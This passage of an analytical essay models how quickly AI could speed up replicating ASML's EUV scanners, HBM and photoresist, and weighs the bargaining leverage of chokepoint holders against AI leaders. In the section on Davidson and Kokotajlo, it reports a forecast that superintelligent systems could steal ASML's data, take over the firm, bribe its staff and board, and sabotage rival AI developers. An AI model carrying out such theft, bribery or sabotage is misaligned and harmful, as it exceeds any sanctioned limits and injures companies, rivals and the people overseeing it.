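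Money helps most with raising output. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares production growth before and after sudden jumps in demand. American fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. A tenfold increase takes about ten years at the first rate and a little over two at the second, which gives an e of 4.6. For American tanks, whose production was already growing fast, the same calculation gives an e of only 1.6.

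But the United States already knew how to build those planes and tanks, while a country reproducing EUV would have to work out how to make the scanner's mirrors. Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison, because the United States made almost none when the war began. Even with massive government funding, building the industry took four years.

Robots could eventually do much more. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US data on 402 industries to calculate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays, compared with every few decades now. Reaching that rate would take time because there would be few robots at the start. Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation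 to take about four. Robots would therefore arrive too late to help with much of a five-year replication effort that began at the same time as the robot build-up.

Binder's calculation also assumes 2017 production methods. It covers making more of what industry already knows how to make, so it doesn't estimate how long a country would need to learn to make something new.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the case for even faster growth, with an economy that doubles every week. It describes three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that build copies of themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision. A replication effort that began soon would mostly take place in the first phase, when AI could still raise e, for example by guiding less experienced technicians through night shifts.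 A laboratory that ran 168 hours a week instead of 40 would use its equipment 4.2 times as much. Fabs would gain nothing from this because they already run around the clock.

The gains from these sources don't simply multiply, because each applies to different steps. For a rich government with excellent AI, an overall e of 2 to 4 seems plausible. With s = 10, that would cut the ten-year effort to between 1.9 and 3.3 years. An e above 11 would require eliminating nearly all the slow steps.

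### Steps that are hard to shorten

The imaging mirrors are the clearest example. Zeiss takes months to make each one, and Patel describes the work as quite artisanal, done by probably fewer than a thousand highly specialised people. Patel estimates that each scanner contains roughly 18 mirrors, so building 60 scanners a year requires about a thousand mirrors.

If a follower needed four generations of a mirror before one was good enough, and each took five months, the work would take 20 months. Buying more polishing machines wouldn't shorten a generation, but the follower could polish several versions at once and perhaps need only two or three generations. To finish four generations in six months, it would have to make and measure each in about six weeks. AI could help by predicting where the polishing tool will leave errors, but someone would still have to remove the material and measure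 the surface.

Some learning also requires many hours of operation. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 hours of running and engineers need to see it 20 times to understand it, one scanner would need 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years. Ten scanners would need 12 weeks, but the country would first have to make ten sets of mirrors. Using more scanners also wouldn't shorten a year-long endurance test.

ASML assembles each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then reassembles and tests it there. Patel says this takes many months. A follower could avoid some of that time by building its first scanners next to the fab that will use them.

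### Where the model is wrong

The model's biggest flaw is that it treats s and e as separate, even though better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. If an AI system learned from one failed test what engineers would have needed three to discover, the physical work would shrink even though no machine ran faster. The physical work in the example could therefore take less than 5.7 years, even in a country with no robots and no extra money. The model counts this reduction as part of e, but much of it would come from the same AI that raises s.

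The model also adds up the stages as if each began only after the previous one ended. In practice they overlap, which can reduce the time AI saves. A team might spend two years designing a scanner while builders spend those two years on a mirror factory. If AI cut the design work to two months, the team would still have to wait for the factory. AI would save time only if it also simplified the factory or let construction start earlier.

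A single value for e also hides the slowest steps. If five of the 5.7 physical years went ten times faster but the other 0.7 could not be shortened, the physical work would take 1.2 years, and the overall e would be less than 5. For the same reason, one test that has to run for a year rules out finishing in six months, however fast everything else goes.

Finally, the model assumes that nothing fails. A fault found during qualification can send engineers back to the design, and AI speeds up the redesign but not the manufacture of new parts. Repeating the parts stage once would add two years of physical work to the example.

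### The same estimate for HBM and photoresist

The model gives much shorter times for HBM and photoresist, mainly because the ordinary times are shorter. The splits between thinking and physical work are again guesses.

| | EUV scanner | HBM | Photoresist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary time (years) | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Thinking years | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Physical years | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Total with s = 10, e = 1 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
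| Total with s = 10, e = 2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| e needed for six months with instant thinking | 11.4 | 4 | 5 |

The HBM column applies to a country that already has a DRAM maker, such as CXMT. An e of 4 may not be achievable for HBM, because a new wafer takes more than two quarters to become a finished stack. Even two complete attempts in sequence would take over a year, which limits e to about 2. Raising e further would require moving wafers through the factory faster. Experiments on stacking alone, using existing chips, would be quicker.

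AI can help more at the start of photoresist development, since chemists can mix and test many small samples at once. This estimate assumes that one of the 2.5 physical years goes to testing formulas and the rest to scaling up and qualification. If AI cut the number of formula tests sixfold, the median reduction in Adesiji and colleagues' review, and s were 10, the total would be about 1.8 years. Scaling up and qualification would take 18 months of that, and there is no evidence yet that AI helps with them.

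### The head starts of the United States and China

Neither country would start an EUV effort from nothing. Patel says two of the four main modules in ASML's scanner come from the United States: Cymer's light source and the stage that moves the mask, made in Connecticut. The optics and the wafer stage come from Europe. The United States also has leading makers of etching, deposition and inspection tools, whose engineers know how to build precise machines for fabs.

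These advantages would not shorten the parts stage much. A country would develop the parts in parallel, so the stage lasts as long as the slowest part, which is probably the mirrors. Even the light source needs a German laser. Allied suppliers could fill many of the gaps, but according to AI Futures Project, ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics.

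If American expertise halved the design stage and shortened integration by a quarter, the effort would take 7.9 years by ordinary means instead of ten, a saving of 2.1 years. With s = 10 and e = 1, the same expertise would save only 0.8 years, cutting the effort from 6.1 years to 5.3. Much of this expertise is knowledge that would otherwise take years of thinking to acquire, so it is worth less to a country whose AI thinks quickly.

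China starts with a prototype, a large stock of imported DUV scanners to study, and several years of work by its own suppliers. Stanciuc reports that Huawei is funding those suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC's fabs. UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years and sees a surge of patents on light sources and lasers as a sign of progress. But Tom's Hardware writes that chips below 10 nanometres would need redesigned scanners and several more years.

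Tom's Hardware reports that a company linked to SiCarrier has filed patents on tin-oxide photoresist materials similar to those JSR sells for EUV. But a patented material is still far from being a qualified product, and AI Futures Project estimates that the domestic share of even the older KrF and ArF resists is below 1%, which is lower than other estimates.

The prototype means that China has already done much of the design work. AI Futures Project's earliest date for EUV production is 2037, which leaves about ten years. If the remaining stages have the same mix as in the example, 27% of that time is thinking. If China had AI with s = 10 at the start of 2027, it would finish in 2034 with e = 1, or late in 2030 with e = 2. The second date is close to Patel's forecast that China will have working EUV tools by 2030, though he doesn't expect it to be able to make many by then.

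China probably also has the advantage in construction. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes as little as six to nine months there and two years or more in most Western countries. Their figures are for factories that make products such as cars and robots, and a mirror factory would probably take longer in either place. But if it took two years in the United States and nine months in China, and the other work had to wait for it, China would gain 15 months, more than American expertise saved in the calculation with s = 10.

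Patel thinks the outcome depends on how soon AI pays off. If that happens quickly, the United States should increase its lead, because its companies are spending far more on AI data centres. If it takes until 2035, China has time to complete its own chip supply chain. Davidson and MacAskill raise the related possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to general AI and still win the industrial one. In the model, the United States would then have the higher s and China the higher e. A country with s = 3 and e = 2 finishes in 4.3 years, almost two years sooner than one with s = 10 and e = 1.

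## Whether an AI leader could do without ASML, and who would hold the stronger hand

Even if AI made thinking ten times faster and physical work went twice as fast, an EUV scanner would still take 3.3 years to replicate in the worked estimate. During those years, ASML could charge a high price for its machines, and the Dutch government could ask for access to the best AI in return. In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed about whether an AI company with a big enough lead would have to accept such terms.

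### Davidson and Kokotajlo on replacing ASML

If a company developed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, about six months before anyone else, Davidson thinks it would do better to work with ASML than to replace it. It could do so by selling AI to ASML or buying ASML. Hacking would not be enough to replace ASML, because ASML keeps sensitive data on machines with no internet connection and much of the rest is in its employees' heads. ASML's factories also took many years of its suppliers' output to build, so even a far more efficient newcomer would need many months to catch up. And ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up, which would reduce the leader's advantage.

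Kokotajlo agrees that ASML is one of the hardest companies to do without, but expects superintelligent systems to do so anyway. They could steal the data, take over the firm or bribe its staff and perhaps its board. They could pay ASML's suppliers enough to switch sides, and then build their own machines in under six months. Holding out for a higher price would not help ASML much, because the AI company would keep its best technology for itself.

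| | Davidson | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | About six months; large, but others catch up once progress in AI software slows | About six months, which could mean research 100 times faster than the runner-up's |
| Rivals' access to AI | Competing companies probably sell it abroad | The leader keeps the best AI and may sabotage rivals |
| Speed of physical work | The stock of machines and factories doubles about once a year at first | Possibly much faster, with a 5% to 50% chance of microscopic robots within three months |

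Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree less than the table suggests. Davidson also gives the microscopic robots a more than 5% chance, and considers sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If the leader could hold back every rival for years, ASML would have no reason to wait for one of them.

The cases partly support both Davidson and Kokotajlo. Hackers have broken into ASML several times, so its data are less safe than Davidson assumes, but China still has no production EUV machine. Kokotajlo is right that staff are worth recruiting, since the Shenzhen project depended on former ASML engineers, but even with them it took about six years to build a prototype.

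Six months is very short by the time model, even with all the help Kokotajlo describes. If ASML's suppliers switched sides, the AI company could skip the design and parts stages, leaving 1.4 years of thinking and 3.1 years of physical work. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, the remaining work would take 20 months if physical work went twice as fast and 11 months if it went four times as fast. If ASML's own engineers also joined and halved the remaining work, the 11 months would fall to five and a half.

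So in the model, six months is possible only if the company gets nearly everything ASML has, which is closer to a takeover than to replication. A takeover would be expensive, since ASML's market value passed $700 billion in June 2026 (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The Dutch government would probably try to block it. Luring away ASML's suppliers would not increase the total number of scanners at first, because every mirror Zeiss made for the new company would be one fewer for ASML.

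None of these cases involved superintelligence, so they can't rule out that it would find a way to make chips without EUV. They are better evidence about AI that is very good at research but still has to order parts and wait for tests.

ASML's ability to wait depends on who the runner-up is. If it is another American company, Washington could forbid the deal. If it is Chinese, the Netherlands would first have to lift its export ban. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, points out that looser controls would open up revenue in China but raise political risk by reducing Europe's alignment with Washington.

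Recent events give some support to both views of rivals' access to AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, then lifted the restrictions after almost three weeks of negotiations with the company. A government can evidently cut foreigners off overnight, as Kokotajlo's view requires, but Davidson would expect companies that earn money abroad to resist.

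### Accepting a short loss of output

Davidson also argues that if AI raised the United States from about a quarter of world output to more than half, it could stop trading and still eventually outgrow everyone else. Davidson considers such a rise plausible because Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the United States then stopped trading and output everywhere fell by two thirds, it would still produce more than half of what was left, and in Davidson's model larger economies grow faster once AI can do most work.

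The faster the economy grew, the less the loss would matter. An economy that has lost two thirds of its output has to double about 1.6 times to recover. That takes 37 years at 3% growth a year, 19 months if output doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. A government that wanted to dominate might accept 19 months of reduced output. It might not have to, because a believable threat to do without its trading partners could get it better terms from them.

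Chips are a bad product to give up this way, though, because the fast growth comes from AI, and AI needs chips. A country that lost access to new scanners would recover more slowly than these figures suggest. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden break, and that would suit replication much better, since the country could keep buying from ASML while it developed its own machines.

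The United States would also have to do this without its allies. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output, but that bloc includes the Netherlands and Japan, so it has no need to replace ASML. If a country produces less than half of world output, the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. The United States would also have to stop its own companies from selling their technology abroad, and Davidson doubts that it is coordinated enough to do so.

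### When a chokepoint gives leverage

A threat to withhold a product is strong only if the leading power would run short before it could make its own. Its reserves are the machines it has installed, its spare parts and the chips it already owns. If these reserves last one year and replication takes four, it faces three years of shortage.

How far ahead the leader is in AI also matters. A country that is two years ahead and can replace the product in one year may choose to accept the shortage, because it will probably still be ahead when the replacement is ready. If replacement takes four years, rivals that can still buy from the holder may overtake it before then. Holders therefore have more leverage when the race is close. Because a shortage slows the leader without stopping it, a two-year lead could last more than two years.

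Installed scanners are a large reserve. Suppose a country's fabs have 100 EUV scanners and would normally add 30 a year. After three years without deliveries, they would have 100 instead of 190. The fabs could make as many chips as before, but only about half as many as planned. If ASML also withheld service and a tenth of the scanners failed each year, 73 would be left. Photoresist is a much smaller reserve because it keeps for only three to six months. Japan could therefore do damage sooner by refusing to sell EUV resist than the Netherlands could by refusing to sell scanners.

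A country can also keep competing for a while with the chips it already has, especially if its government puts them in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have about 4.6 million AI processors at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. A cluster of 500,000 would use only 11% of China's total. But the paper also cites forecasts that training a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030, and three million would be 65% of China's 2025 total. If models keep growing like this, a fixed stock of chips will keep a country competitive for only a few years.

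Slow replication isn't enough to make a cut-off effective. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* adds two conditions: the cut-off has to hurt the leading power more than it hurts the chokepoint's holder, and the holder has to withstand retaliation for long enough. Dylan based these conditions on interviews with former American and Dutch officials.

### What the holders could do

ASML's quickest way to pressure a country that already has its scanners is to stop servicing them. ASML supports its customers' EUV machines around the clock, and its night team in Arizona gives the day team a list of problems each morning. Some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the light source, require skills that engineers learn only from experience. But some of those engineers live in the customer's country, which could hire them. Spare parts from Europe, especially mirrors, would be harder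 to replace.

ASML can also keep improving its machines. If its light source reaches 1,000 watts by 2030, a country that had spent years copying a 250-watt scanner would still want to buy from ASML. This gives ASML the most leverage over a leading power that needs the world's best chips, and less over one that has already lost its supplier and would use whatever it could make.

Holders of chokepoint technologies would be stronger if they acted together. At present each EU country decides on its own export controls, so any retaliation over ASML falls on the Netherlands alone. Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, proposes moving these decisions to EU level so that member states share the effects of any retaliation. Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* goes further, proposing a set of retaliatory measures, triggers agreed in advance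 and a solidarity fund for companies hurt by export controls.

The EU already has a tool of this kind, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows countermeasures such as tariffs. Innovation Origins reports that a Dutch politician proposed using it over ASML in 2023. Getting enough countries to agree is the hard part. In *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's decline, the EU tries in 2029 to use its trade powers to get better access to American AI, but too few members vote for it. The scenario recommends a smaller coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, France and countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain.

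Such a coalition could withhold several products at once. A leading power could work on the replacements in parallel, so the total time would be less than the sum of the separate times, but every replacement would have to succeed. If it had to replace four products and each effort had an independent 70% chance of succeeding within four years, the chance of having all four by then would be 24%.

Supplying a rival, as Davidson suggests, may be the most powerful threat, because the leading power could lose its lead as well as its supplies. It is also the most likely to provoke retaliation. Chokepoint holders could make a less drastic demand, such as guaranteed access to leading AI models in return for steady deliveries. This access would also give ASML better AI for its own research and make it harder to catch up with.

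### Why ASML has given the Netherlands little leverage so far

The best evidence comes from the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling advanced DUV scanners to China. Dylan concludes that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. The Dutch seemed at first to have some influence, because the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which one official publicly called a down payment, and ASML kept shipping scanners to China for months after the two governments made a deal. But according to Dylan, the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance.

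None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They mostly wanted to keep good relations with allies. Former officials may play down how much another country influenced them. The Netherlands also never threatened to withhold machines from American companies, so the talks show how weak the Dutch were at protecting ASML's sales to China but are less informative about what would happen if the Dutch cut off an AI leader.

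American technology in ASML's machines, above all the light source, does much to weaken the company's bargaining position. ASML also makes EUV scanners under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology or software. ASML could try to design out the American parts, and fear of this was one reason for American restraint, according to both Dylan and the Centre for European Reform (2024). But ASML would then have to reproduce those parts itself, starting with the light source.

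A cut-off would also ruin ASML. Casteels writes that less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, and ASML said it had sold nothing there in 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*). To cut off American AI companies, the Netherlands would have to cut off their main chipmaker, TSMC, which is ASML's largest customer. The damage would spread to ASML's suppliers, which it paid €16 billion in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

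The company and the government don't always want the same thing either. In 2023 Dutch officials were surprised by how many DUV scanners ASML had sold to China. *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said Europe's leading companies may leave if they do not get enough support.

The MATCH Act, a new test of Dutch influence, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American export controls. If they refused, the United States would extend its own rules to any machine with even one American component. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that Congress is due to vote in December 2026 and that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd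 Sjoerdsma, says the Netherlands cannot accept the law.

*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission against the bill and has raised the possibility of EU countermeasures if it passes. So far this is lobbying, and nobody has publicly threatened to withhold EUV scanners. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) says that even if the bill passes, the White House could choose not to enforce its toughest parts. It also warns that China might retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its scanners in China. China's 2025 export controls on rare earths hurt European companies even though China imposed them in response to American trade measures.

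The United States therefore has the stronger bargaining position against the Netherlands alone, even though it could not replace ASML for years. A coalition that included Japan, Germany and South Korea would meet Dylan's conditions more easily, but its members also depend on American technology and military protection. Many holders of chokepoint technologies are joining the American side instead. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for coordinating chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026, and Japan and South Korea are also members.

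If China led in AI, the chokepoint holders would have less left to threaten it with, because they already refuse to sell it EUV machines. They could still stop servicing the imported DUV scanners China uses to make its most advanced chips. That would hurt China more than a new ban on EUV sales, but the Netherlands would face the Chinese retaliation that Reiners describes.

### How a threat speeds up replication

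A threat to cut supplies gives the other side a reason to start replacing them. *The Limits of Leverage* (guywj) compares such a threat to a bee sting, which the bee can use only once. South Korea had its own high-purity hydrogen fluoride ready for mass production within six months of Japan's restrictions. After China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, several large economies expanded their industrial policies to make themselves harder to cut off, according to HCSS's *Navigating the great game of chokepoints* (2024).

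ASML makes the same argument about its own sales. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing tools (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in making this argument, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the growth of Chinese etching and deposition tools under export controls supports the claim.

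A holder can lose most of its leverage by giving advance warning. If replication takes 3.3 years and the leading power's reserves last one year, a sudden cut-off would leave it short for 2.3 years. If the holder issued a threat two years before acting and the leading power started work at once, the shortage would last less than four months. Stockpiling during those two years might prevent it altogether.

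Starting early doesn't guarantee success. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and seven years later China still isn't known to have made a working chip with its own EUV scanner. But if AI cuts replication from decades to a few years, holders of chokepoint technologies will have much less time between making a threat and losing the power to carry it out. They may get more from long-term contracts that exchange machines for access to AI, which give the leading power less reason to build its own machines.
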